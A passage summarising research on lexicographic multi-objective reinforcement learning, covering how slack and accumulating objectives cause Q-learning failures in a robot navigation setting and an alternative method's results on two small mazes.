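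Tercan and Prabhu report that a uniform slack leads to similar contradictions. The slack has to allow at least one extra step for the robot to take a quieter detour. But waiting also uses one extra step, and the robot can choose to wait again at its next decision. The problem disappears if the second objective is to save time, because waiting then makes the robot do worse on that objective. They suggest that this is why earlier experiments did not reveal the problem.

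Earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues had found another failure when the top objective accumulates during the trip. If the robot is allowed up to 2 minutes of exposure per trip, whether it can accept another minute depends on how much it has already had. Q-learning chooses actions from the current state alone, so the state would have to include the exposure so far.

Tercan and Prabhu's alternative improves the top objective until it reaches its required level, then improves the next, making only policy changes that should not harm the objectives above. It does not estimate the value of individual actions. They trained it ten times on each of two small mazes. Seven runs produced policies that succeeded in 90% of episodes when the top objective was penalties for bad squares, but only four did when it was reaching the goal.
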